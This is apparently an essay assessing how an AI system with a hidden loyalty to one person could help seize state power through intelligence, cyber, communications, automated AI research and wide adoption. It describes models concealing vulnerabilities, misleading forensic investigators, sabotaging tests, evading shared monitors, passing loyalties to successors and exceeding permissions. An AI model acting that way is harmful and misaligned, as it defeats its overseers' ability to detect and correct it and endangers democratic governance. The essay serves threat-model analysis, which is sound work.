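AISI's tests did not involve a secret loyalty either, but one of them bears on whether a model will stay within its assigned task. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI gave models a cyber evaluation to complete in a scenario simulated entirely by another AI. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The safeguards were off here too, and no real system was at risk.

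A secretly loyal AI assigned to defend the government's networks might not have to break in anywhere. A defensive model needs permission to read many systems and perhaps to change them, and it learns where they are weak before anyone else does. It could report most of the flaws it finds and conceal the rest. A compromised coding assistant could also add flaws of its own. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports that the US National Security Agency uses AI models mainly to look for exploitable weaknesses. Forethought recommends using powerful AI to strengthen the defences of governments and essential infrastructure, with several people closely monitoring its work. This is probably good advice, but it gives the AI the access that a principal would want, so its safety depends heavily on the people doing the monitoring.

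A principal with such access could disable the systems that defenders rely on at a critical moment, or he could create an emergency. In Forethought's executive-coup scenario, a head of state uses AI to launch a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, investigators attribute it to a foreign power, and he invokes emergency powers. This works only if the investigators blame the wrong party. A loyal AI that also did the forensic work could help mislead them, at least for a few days. The best check is an investigator who uses different tools. Before OpenAI's team got in touch, for example, Hugging Face had begun using its own open-source models to reconstruct what had happened.

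Disruption by itself doesn't transfer power to anyone. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days, but this gave the hacker no authority over the department. One of Pistillo and colleagues' insider cases is similar. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for San Francisco's city government, denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network, but this gave him no authority over the city government.

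Cyber operations alone therefore probably wouldn't be enough today. Someone who breaks into a present-day army's computers still has no soldiers, but this could change as armies automate. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a president hacks into a largely robotic army, disables some of the machines and uses the rest to impose martial law. If the machines can fight without people, anyone with access to their software effectively commands the troops, and even an executive with no human supporters might be able to use them.

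### Government communications

"Communications" covers at least three jobs, which give an AI very different amounts of power. An AI that drafts messages writes text for somebody else to approve. An AI that routes them decides who receives each message, when, and how urgent it looks. An AI that authenticates them establishes that a message really came from the president or the chief of staff.

Drafting is the most common use of language models and probably the least dangerous of the three. The model needs only permission to write, and a person reads the text before signing it. A secretly loyal AI could make an order vague or bury the important sentence, but a president trying to stop a coup would probably notice if the AI left the coup out of his order to the garrison.

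Control over message routing could matter more. An AI that sorts messages for a busy headquarters needs permission to hold, forward and prioritise them without asking, which may look like a minor convenience. Suppose the president's order reaches the garrison at 10 p.m. and the AI files it with the routine traffic, so an officer doesn't read it until seven the next morning. The delay only has to last until the coup is over. Nobody has forged or destroyed anything, and the delay could pass for an ordinary mistake.

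Control of authentication would help a principal most. He could send false orders that look genuine. He could also make genuine orders look false, which may be just as useful, because an officer who wants to avoid choosing a side has a good excuse if the president's order fails authentication.

Governments have little reason to have a language model authenticate orders, since keys, codes and call-back procedures already do this. But a model might use its cyber abilities to compromise authentication. Axios reports that during OpenAI's troubles in July, a different model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. This is far short of forging a president's order, but it suggests that keeping AI out of authentication systems is not enough to protect them. Forethought similarly worries that someone with far better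 cyber capabilities could break into military channels.

Banerjee and Aarne borrow a distinction from information security between availability, which means that a system works when people need it, and integrity, which means that nobody has tampered with it. They argue that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to protect availability, because outages cost money straight away, but that integrity gets too little attention. The distinction also matters for messages, because an altered order can look normal when it arrives, whereas everyone notices a dead phone line and, in a crisis, may guess why it failed.

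The main protection is that officials can communicate in other ways, such as by phoning, sending a driver, turning on the television or walking down the corridor. Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 illustrates how many of these routes a plotter might have to close. The plotters held the state broadcaster, but a private news channel aired President Erdoğan's video call to the country. The coup had collapsed by the following day.

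A secretly loyal AI in the Turkish government's own message system could not have stopped that call, because the phone network and the private channel were both outside that system. Even a complete deployment in "government communications" therefore leaves out many of the communications systems that matter in a coup. The AI might have made more difference within the army, by delaying orders to units that were still deciding what to do.

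Control over communications has to be nearly complete. Suppose a president has ten independent ways to reach the public. If the plotters have a 90% chance of blocking each one, their chance of blocking all ten is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%, so he will probably get through. With a 99% chance of blocking each one, their chance of silencing him rises to about 90%. This calculation assumes that the routes are independent. If all ten run over one mobile network, the plotters only have to shut down that network, which makes its operator the chokepoint.

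Getting one message out isn't always enough either. Erdoğan's appeal reached crowds and opposition parties that were ready to resist the coup. The same appeal from a president everybody hated might have had no effect. If the plotters had been holding Erdoğan, open channels would not have helped him. A few soldiers who detain a president can do more to silence him than an AI in every ministry, which is another reason the principal's existing supporters matter so much.

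AI may have made the Turkish plotters' problem easier in one way, because they could now claim that a genuine call from the president was an AI-generated fake. In 2016 few viewers would have doubted that he was the man on the phone. Today some officers looking for a reason to wait might accept the claim. People would probably stop believing it once he appeared in person or several people who knew him vouched for him, but an hour or two of doubt could be valuable in a coup.

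Plotters could instead try to shut down all communications, but a total blackout would warn people that something was wrong, and plotters need working channels to convince everyone that they have won. A loyal AI could in theory let the principal's messages through and hold back his opponents'. Even so, control of government communications doesn't look sufficient alone. It might give a principal who already has armed supporters an advantage for a few hours. An executive with no supporters could perhaps issue false orders in the president's name, but only until someone checked with the president.

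### Controlling all three at once

The three functions are much more dangerous in combination, because the check on each one often depends on another. A minister who doubts an intelligence briefing phones a general. An officer who doubts an order asks the security staff whether the message system is sound. Security staff who find an intruder ask the intelligence service who is behind it. If one model family does much of the work in all three functions, each of these people may unknowingly be relying on AI with the same secret loyalty.

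A secretly loyal AI in intelligence, cyber and communications roles might be enough for a general with a few hundred armed supporters. The AI would hide his preparations, disable some of the defenders' systems and delay their orders, and he would need to hold the capital only until other officers concluded that he had won. This seems more likely to work in a country with few independent media than in one like Turkey, where a private channel could put the president on air. The AI might need to be deployed in only a few well-chosen offices for each function.

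Controlling intelligence, cyber and communications functions probably isn't enough for an executive with no armed supporters, as long as soldiers are human. He could leave a government confused and poorly informed, but someone would still have to arrest the ministers and give orders that people will follow afterward. Controlling information reduces the number of armed supporters a principal needs, but not obviously to zero.

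The table gives the author's own assessment of each function, for a state whose weapons still need human crews.

| Function | Leverage | Permissions needed | Independent checks | Could it suffice alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | High before a coup, because it can hide a plot; lower once troops move | Read widely, rank reports and write summaries | Rival agencies with their own tools, raw reports, informants, outside observers | No for a military coup; it could contribute a lot to a slow executive coup |
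| Cyber operations | Potentially very high, because it can extend the AI's reach into other functions | Read many systems and change some; a capable model may exceed its permissions | Security staff who don't rely on the model, outside investigators, manual fallbacks | Probably not now; possibly if armies come to rely on autonomous weapons |
| Government communications | High for a few hours; drafting gives the least and authentication the most | Write drafts; hold and reorder messages; issue or verify credentials | Call-backs, meetings in person, private media, phone networks outside government | No; it could help a principal who already has armed supporters |

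## The case that the AI developer's own systems come first

On this view, the chief executive of an AI company should start with the company's own systems, because he runs the organisation that trains the models, even though he may have no soldiers. He would make the research systems loyal to himself and let them help build the next models. Customers would then use those models in armies and ministries without his having to arrange it.

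In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to its developer. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems this way first, and perhaps never to release some of them. They also worry that a company could accumulate power this way without outsiders noticing. A chief executive could therefore have a very capable model working for him before any general or minister knew it existed.

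### Why automated AI research might be the earliest danger

Banerjee thinks three capabilities could make a secret loyalty catastrophic, and he worries most about automated AI research because he expects it soonest. An AI that can train its successor without help can pass on its loyalty with no further action from the principal. He thinks the AI's best strategy is to do this, behave well for a long time, and act only when it or a descendant has enough leverage to win. Every leading AI company is racing to automate its research, so the developer would give the AI the job it needs in the ordinary course of business.

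Banerjee also thinks instilling a lasting loyalty will be too hard for one researcher without a lot of help from AI. A principal would therefore probably wait until his company had an automated researcher, and then have it do the work. This seems plausible for an executive who can't ask his engineers to do it. It's less clear that a foreign intelligence service with its own experts would have to wait.

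One of Banerjee's alternatives is superhuman persuasion. An AI with this ability might not need to hide its loyalty by technical means, because it could convince its overseers that the loyalty didn't exist or was acceptable. There is some evidence for a much weaker effect. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent covertly favoured 86% of the time. It would help to know how often they would have chosen it anyway. Even a large effect on such choices would not show that an AI could persuade people to accept a dictator.

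The other alternative is control of robots or other physical systems, which Banerjee thinks may take a long time to arrive. Somebody also has to build the machines and put them in useful places. Persuasion requires contact with the people to be persuaded. An AI company can automate its research without anyone else's cooperation, which is a good reason to expect a loyal AI to start there. But research only produces more AI and can't act on a government directly, as persuasion and robots can, so the earliest dangerous deployment may not be the one that determines who governs.

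### From a loyal research model to loyal successors

The principal first has to make an internal research model loyal without anyone stopping him. Banerjee thinks overseers have some advantages here. He counts about 25 high-priority suspects, mostly senior officials and company leaders, or 500 to 2,000 people if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. A principal who relies on an automated researcher must also tell it what he wants, probably in plain language, so overseers could catch him by reading their conversations. This only works if someone the principal can't overrule keeps the logs and reads them.

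The loyalty then has to survive further training. In Banerjee's example, someone adds a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, and it has to last through three more months of legitimate training. Developers also keep updating models after release, so the loyalty may never be safe from being trained away.

A toy calculation shows how much depends on reliable copying. If a loyalty has an 80% chance of passing intact and undetected from each model to the next, its chance of surviving four generations is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the chance at each step is 95%, it rises to about 81%. In reality the chance would vary between steps, because later models may be better at preserving the loyalty and overseers may have better tools for finding it. If the loyalty fades, the principal is left with an honest model, but if somebody discovers it, he might go to prison.

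The copying could also harm the principal. A model that can pass on loyalty to him without the company's monitors noticing could presumably pass on aims of its own too. He would then have a successor that falsely claimed to serve him, and he might have no way to tell.

Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar process for AI with no human principal, which they call a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned research system influences how its successor is trained and sabotages the tests that would have exposed the problem. The successor inherits the misalignment and is more capable. A secretly loyal system would have both the same access and a human ally.

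Testing each generation with general-purpose tests may not break the cycle. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. More targeted tests might do better, because an auditor looking for a secret loyalty can work through a list of likely principals, checking how the model behaves when each one's interests are at stake.

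### From the company to the state

A government then has to adopt the secretly loyal model, but it might buy from a competitor instead or ask competitors to examine the product. The developer might also never offer the model for sale. Stix and colleagues think companies may increasingly keep their best systems to themselves for competitive reasons. This would help a principal hide a loyal model from outside auditors, but it would also prevent the model from advising a general.

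The principal could sell a weaker model with the same loyalty, but it would probably be worse at judging when to act and at hiding its intentions. The gap between internal and released models can also widen for harmless reasons. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at spotting misuse.

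Even after a sale, the customer decides which functions and permissions the model gets, so the principal depends on people who don't work for him.

### What the published scenarios need outside the company

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published a detailed version of this story, Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. OpenBrain, a fictional company, has hundreds of thousands of AI coders by July 2027. Its chief executive fears the government will soon push him aside. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses requests and doesn't log conversations, so Banerjee's proposed check on his conversations isn't available. A few compliant employees give him the remaining access he needs, and his AI makes the next model, Agent-4, secretly loyal to him.

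The government then sets up an oversight committee and removes the executive's special access, but it is too late. Agent-4 talks other committee members out of grabbing power for themselves and passes the loyalty on to Agent-5. In early 2028, the company and its AI lobby the government to combine the country's AI computing power in one project. Rival executives demand an audit by their own AIs, but Agent-5 is capable enough to fool those AIs.

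Agent-5 spreads through the economy, the government and the military. It writes speeches for the executive, gives his rivals slightly worse help, and influences what people see on social media. A politician close to the executive wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The executive gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people, and ends up holding the real power while the president keeps the title. He never needs to stage a military coup, though he probably could, using flaws that Agent-5 has hidden in the Pentagon's weapons.

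Kastner writes that the executive is in "an essentially winning position" once Agent-4 is loyal, before most of this happens. If so, the developer's own systems would be nearly enough to seize power. But the rest of the story depends heavily on adoption outside the company. Agent-5 has to advise politicians, run or write the software behind social media, and operate the data centres that rival companies used. If the government had kept it out of all those roles, the executive would have had only an extraordinary research assistant and some influence over a committee. He might still have won by hacking or by building weapons in private, but he would then have relied more on a huge lead in capability than on other people's trust.

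Forethought's story about Dr Nathan Reeves also starts with deployment inside an AI developer, but the further deployments Reeves needs are different from those Kastner's executive needs. Reeves wins through the army's secretly loyal weapons, so he doesn't need a personality cult or a friendly election result. The army has to trust his AI with weapons near the White House, but most of the economy needn't use it. Kastner's executive could manage without robot soldiers, but he needs his AI to be used almost everywhere in civilian life.

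Readers of Kastner's scenario disagreed about whether the civilian route would work. One commenter doubted that subtle manipulation could improve the executive's odds more than about tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, or that TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power by adjusting its feed. Kastner replied that the executive already had power and prestige, and that Agent-5 would know what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. The commenter eventually agreed that success was likely if the AI was wildly superhuman at politics. Kastner's reply seems reasonable, but it makes wide deployment more important, because the AI can only know and influence all those people if they all use it.

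The AI Futures Project team puts the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 70%, the overall probability is 1.4% to 14%. The estimate covers every way an executive might do it, so the probability of Kastner's particular story is lower. Including small groups of plotters would raise the total. These are a few people's guesses, and the tenfold range suggests they disagree.

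Kastner also makes some strong assumptions, namely that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what goals it has, that one company is well ahead of the others, and that its chief executive is willing to seize power. Kastner admits that the first two are in tension, since it's hard to see how a developer could be sure of instilling the right goals without being able to inspect them. The executive has the same problem, because an AI that serves him would look much the same from outside as one that is using him. Kastner suggests that this might deter people from trying.

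### How far companies had automated AI research by late 2026

In Kastner's story, AI runs most of the company's software research before the executive acts. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how close they are to this, though each chose its own measures.

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues explain that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Anthropic said that Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

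OpenAI said in September that, by its own metrics, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026). Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August, and 5.7 by November. These figures measure how long agents run. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours spread over many agents, so it doesn't show that AI did three times as much research as the humans.

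The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, it concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

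Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR gave little weight to employees' own impressions, including informal Slack polls suggesting that the latest model made them 12 times as productive.

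Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones (filing quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

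None of this shows that AI research has started a sustained acceleration of itself. If AI help doubles the pace of progress and the pace then stays constant, a company makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace every year. For the acceleration to be sustained, each improvement would have to increase the pace again. METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent this over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. It also noted that its benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the speed-up, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and made few contributions fully autonomously.

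A secretly loyal AI could benefit from automation well before any of this compounds, because it needs influence over training more than it needs speed, and its influence depends on who checks the work. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's figures that its AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, out of 50 to 100 million on its most-used internal platform. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. Human review is more useful than this ratio suggests, because the monitors have already picked out suspicious cases. But it depends on those monitors, which may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch. If they also had the same secret loyalty, they could choose not to flag the cases that mattered.

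People at these companies still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to start big training runs or release models. This should make it harder for an AI to create a successor entirely on its own terms, though a loyal research model might not need to make those decisions if it could influence the training that people had approved. Human control also gives no protection if the AI's principal is one of the people making the decisions.

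Amodei's November essay describes a delay meant to give people time to study each new model before it can influence its successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model work on future models, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A patient model could behave well throughout either period, so the safeguard depends on what people find out in that time. Anthropic exempts safety work from the rule, so a new model could be helping with safety research while people are still deciding whether to trust it.

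## The case that wide use across government and the economy is needed

In Kastner's scenario, an executive wins because almost everyone in civilian life already uses his AI. In Forethought's, Dr Reeves needs only secretly loyal weapons, but the scenario ends when he declares himself head of state. Within a week he would have to pay pensions, collect taxes, keep power stations fuelled and keep millions of people working. Some would say that he would not control the country until he could do this, and that he could do it against people's wishes only if AI loyal to him were in use almost everywhere.

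Wide use could help a principal in three ways. It could keep the country running after a seizure, when people refuse to work for him. It could shift public opinion in his favour beforehand. It could also bring his AI's work into a chokepoint that never installed the AI.

### Governing after a seizure

In *The Anti-Coup*, Sharp and Jenkins describe plotters as seizing both "physical and political control" of the state apparatus. Robots around a palace provide physical control, but political control also requires officials to carry out the new ruler's orders, and most officials work far from the palace.

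In *The Power of Noncooperation in Reversing the Illegitimate Overthrow of Governments*, the political scientist Stephen Zunes (2016) describes two ways that refusing to cooperate can deny coup plotters control. Plotters don't control the state apparatus if civil servants and the security services won't cooperate. Even with much of that apparatus in their hands, they don't control the country as long as local governments, independent institutions and the general population refuse to cooperate. In a later study, Zunes (2017) examined eight coup attempts that popular resistance defeated, including Bolivia's in 1978 and Burkina Faso's in 2015, and four in which resistance failed. He chose these cases to learn how resistance works, so they don't show how often it succeeds.

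Vigorous public resistance to a coup is rare, partly because almost nobody prepares for it. Another reason, which Davidson gave on AXRP, is that once people believe the armed forces back the new regime, opposing it will only get them into trouble, so they have an incentive to work within it. He thought the hard part was over by then, and that the main remaining task was settling how institutions would relate to the new leader.

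If Davidson is right, a new ruler usually inherits a working administration and doesn't need AI to replace it. Wide use of AI then matters only if many people refuse to cooperate, which may depend on who the ruler is. A general or an elected president can claim some authority over the officials he inherits, but the head of a software company can't, so he might face much more refusal.

### Replacing people who strike or refuse

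Forethought argues that a ruler with sufficiently advanced AI might defeat strikes and civil disobedience by replacing the participants. He could later replace his own supporters too, and would then need nobody's consent.

Davidson applied this to the Ghanaian regime that gave up power. The regime needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function well. He suggested that a similar regime with powerful enough AI might have automated the parts of society that wouldn't cooperate.

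The argument requires AI to be deployed widely because strikers can choose where to strike. A ruler whose AI ran the tax office and the banks could still face empty shops if dockers and lorry drivers stopped work. He would have to be able to replace workers in every sector the country can't do without for more than a few days.

Even within one sector, the share of work that AI can do may be a misleading guide. Suppose that an electricity company employs 1,000 people and AI can do the work of 950 of them. If everybody walks out, the company can still balance supply and send bills. But if the other 50 are the crews who repair broken lines, the strike still works, only more slowly, as one district after another loses power. It's easier for 50 people to organise a strike than for 1,000. (It is also easier for a ruler to bribe or threaten 50 people, so automation doesn't clearly favour the strikers.)

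Much of the work that is hardest to replace is physical. Forethought assumes that AI will be able to do it, and cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 once robots are mass-produced. It accepts that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Until then, this part of the argument applies much more to clerks and analysts than to dockers.

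A principal might not need all this AI in place before the seizure. If he controls the developer, he could order ministries and companies to adopt its models afterwards, when he would no longer have to hide their loyalty. But he would have to install the AI before the strikes did too much damage. Software for offices with digital records might be ready fairly quickly, but automating the docks would require building robots. AI already running on the day of the coup would give him a head start.

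Much of that AI wouldn't have to be loyal to him. A system that pays pensions will probably keep paying them whoever is in charge, and most people would want it to. So wide use of honest AI could weaken a strike against a usurper. A secret loyalty would matter more for work that an honest system might refuse, such as drawing up charges against the strike's leaders. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents.

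A ruler also needs money. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens, and Forethought thinks revenue from taxing AI projects could have a similar effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a related process that doesn't require a coup, in which AI replaces people in administration, security and justice, average citizens contribute less tax, and the state therefore loses less by reducing their power. But a tax on AI can fund a government only if AI produces a large share of the country's output. This is another reason holding power against the public's wishes would require AI to be widely used in the economy as well as in government.

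80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* suggests that the advantage would tend to reinforce itself, since people in power could use AI to make their regime more secure. That seems plausible for a ruler who gets through the first few months, but it doesn't help him much in the first week, when he may still depend on the people he hopes to replace.

### Shifting opinion before a seizure

A principal would have less need to replace people if those people wanted him in charge. In Forethought's executive-coup story, the head of state's party wins landslide elections with carefully targeted messages. A secretly loyal chatbot could in principle do something similar for anyone by arguing for its principal while its users thought they were getting neutral advice.

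The best recent evidence on whether AI is persuasive enough comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical.

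The AI beat every group of humans. It beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6. It also beat 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and the researchers had paid them to prepare.

The AI remained more persuasive than the debaters even after they had about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and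 12 under those limits. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

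Most of the effect didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

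A rough calculation illustrates what this could mean for an election. Suppose that 30 million people vote, and a secretly loyal AI has one persuasive conversation with 3 million of them. Assume, very generously, that each one-point shift on the attitude scale leads 1% of those people to switch from one candidate to the other. If all the conversations happen just before the vote, about 387,000 people switch and the margin moves by 2.6 percentage points. If they happen ten months earlier, 57,000 people switch and the margin moves by about 0.4 points. Either shift could decide a very close election, but both are far too small to create a landslide.

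The real effect could be much smaller, because the experiments didn't measure votes. A view on one policy is probably easier to change than a choice between well-known candidates, and in an election the other side also campaigns, perhaps with its own AI. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long conversations are hard to arrange outside a paid study, and that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

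The AI in the experiments was also instructed to persuade, and spent the whole conversation trying to. A secretly loyal assistant would have to fit its persuasion into answers about other subjects. It could hardly make 37 factual claims in favour of its principal while helping someone with a spreadsheet, and if it tried this with millions of people, they would have many chances to notice. It might do better by influencing the same person slightly in hundreds of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect, so any claim about whether this would work is currently a guess.

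If Singh is right that officers back the side they expect to win, a few dozen commanders matter more to a coup than millions of voters, and moving the whole public by two points on a policy question would do little for the plotters. We can't tell from the experiments whether an AI could persuade a colonel to ignore the president's orders. He would risk far more than the £1 at stake in the experiments, and he could seek advice from people he has known for years.

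Even so, I think wide use could matter for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever supplies persuasive AI could tilt political contests by choosing which positions it will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to it. A secret loyalty would let a supplier do this without users knowing. This might help a principal who was already close to winning office, or make people a little less willing to resist him afterwards.

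### Reaching a chokepoint through other people's software

An AI can affect an organisation that has never bought it. A bank may ban a particular coding assistant and still run software that a supplier wrote with it. If the assistant is secretly loyal, its principal may have a way into the bank's systems, even though the assistant isn't on any list of the AI the bank uses.

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a hypothetical set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence has spent years looking for weaknesses in individual programs, but defenders keep repairing them. Since a handful of coding assistants now write most of the code, Chinese intelligence tampers with one of them instead. That assistant, used by millions of engineers, adds a few extra flaws to American software, at a rate low enough to look like ordinary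 mistakes.

Banks, technology companies, defence contractors and government agencies install the code. The agency then uses the flaws to get into payment systems, military systems and industrial controls. Researchers at the AI company find out nine months later. By then nobody can separate the safe code from the rest, and the government and private companies have to rewrite years of work.

The attackers in this story use a backdoor. An assistant with a general loyalty might instead ignore thousands of shopping websites and wait for a component that a defence ministry is likely to install.

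Wide use helps because the principal then doesn't have to know in advance which supplier's code will end up in a chokepoint, or be able to get the AI into the right office directly. If he did know which supplier, one deployment with that supplier might be enough.

Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical makes a stronger case that attackers could gain access than that they could seize power. Reviewers and automated tests might catch the flaws, and someone would still have to find and exploit any that remained. The attackers in the story do enormous damage and Chinese companies gain market share, but China doesn't end up governing the United States.

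Consumer market share is a poor measure of this kind of reach. Suppose one company's chatbot has 200 million users, who mostly ask it about recipes, homework and holidays. Another company has no consumer product, but its assistant helps 200 engineers maintain a login component that every large bank in the country installs. A consumer survey would give the second company a share of zero, even though its AI has influenced the security of all those banks. An investigator would have to trace where the engineers' code went to discover that influence.

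A large share of the consumer market matters for shifting public opinion, but the number of people who chat with a model doesn't measure how much of the country's software it wrote.

### What the adoption figures measure

Access, regular use and delegated authority are easy to confuse. An employee has access to an AI if her employer has bought her a licence, even if she never opens the program. She is a regular user if she asks it for help most days. The AI has delegated authority only if it can take a consequential action, such as releasing a payment, without her approval.

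Ernst & Young reports that 64% of US federal employees use AI regularly, including some who use it only several times a week. Banerjee and Aarne's own summary overstates this as over 60% using AI daily. The figure also doesn't come from an official survey.

Measured by spending, though, the government's adoption of AI looks concentrated in the military. Between August 2022 and August 2023, the potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion, according to Banerjee and Aarne, and made up 95% of all federal AI procurement. But these figures are old, and they measure what the contracts could be worth, not how much anyone used the software. A cheap licence for every clerk could spread AI more widely than one expensive military project.

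Banerjee and Aarne report that AI generates 25–30% of new code at major technology firms, based on statements by the heads of Microsoft and Google. Anthropic's figure is more than 90% by November 2026, so a company that builds AI may be far ahead of the rest. These numbers are relevant to indirect reach because other people go on to use the code. They don't cover companies in general, most of which don't write software for anyone else.

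Hackenburg and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics. Few newspapers or broadcasters could match that scale of regular use, which would matter to a principal who hoped to influence public opinion. The figure doesn't measure whether those people let a chatbot act for them.

None of these figures measures how much authority has been delegated to AI, which matters most for replacing strikers. Suppose a tax agency gives an assistant to 10,000 employees and 6,400 of them use it most days, but the only thing it can do without a human signature is issue small refunds. If the staff walk out, the agency can do very little beyond paying those refunds. Usage could also be 64% at an agency where the AI assesses every return and collects the money by itself, and a strike there might barely hinder a new ruler.

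## The case that no deployment is enough while people hold the key posts

Officials use AI much more often than they let it decide anything. The most sceptical view is that a secretly loyal AI can't take over a state until this changes, however many offices use it. Soldiers obey a general partly because he has the legal authority to command them, which an AI adviser lacks. If the AI recommends something illegal or strange, the general can ignore it or ask somebody else.

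### Why advice may not become power

The relevant arguments are not about secret loyalties, so applying them here takes some extrapolation. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easier, but that a decision also requires judgement about which outcomes matter. They conclude that AI makes people more important in war. An AI might predict very well which units will join a coup, but a colonel still has to decide whether to join.

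In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver, a scholar of civil-military relations, treats soldiers as agents whom civilian leaders can't fully supervise. Soldiers can do what their leaders want, or they can "shirk", which includes stalling. Feaver is mostly concerned with soldiers who frustrate an elected government, but soldiers can obstruct an illegal order the same way, without open mutiny.

Davidson largely agrees with the sceptics about the present, because American soldiers are loyal to the law and would give a president little help with an executive coup. He disagrees about how long this will last. He told AXRP that if robots replace soldiers, current law might allow someone to program them simply to follow the president's instructions.

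Sceptics answer that replacing soldiers will take a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while remaining tools under human control. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations start using those products. In safety-critical work, they expect diffusion to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. An AI capable of running a coup might then exist for many years before any army put it in charge of troops. Kapoor was still presenting this argument in January 2026, at a live recording announced by Authors Alliance (*Future Knowledge live recording*, 2026).

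A reply called *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Adoption may also be faster at the chokepoints a principal cares about. An army that is slow to change its payroll software might be quick to change what its headquarters uses. Leaders can also order an institution to hurry. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the military and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models.

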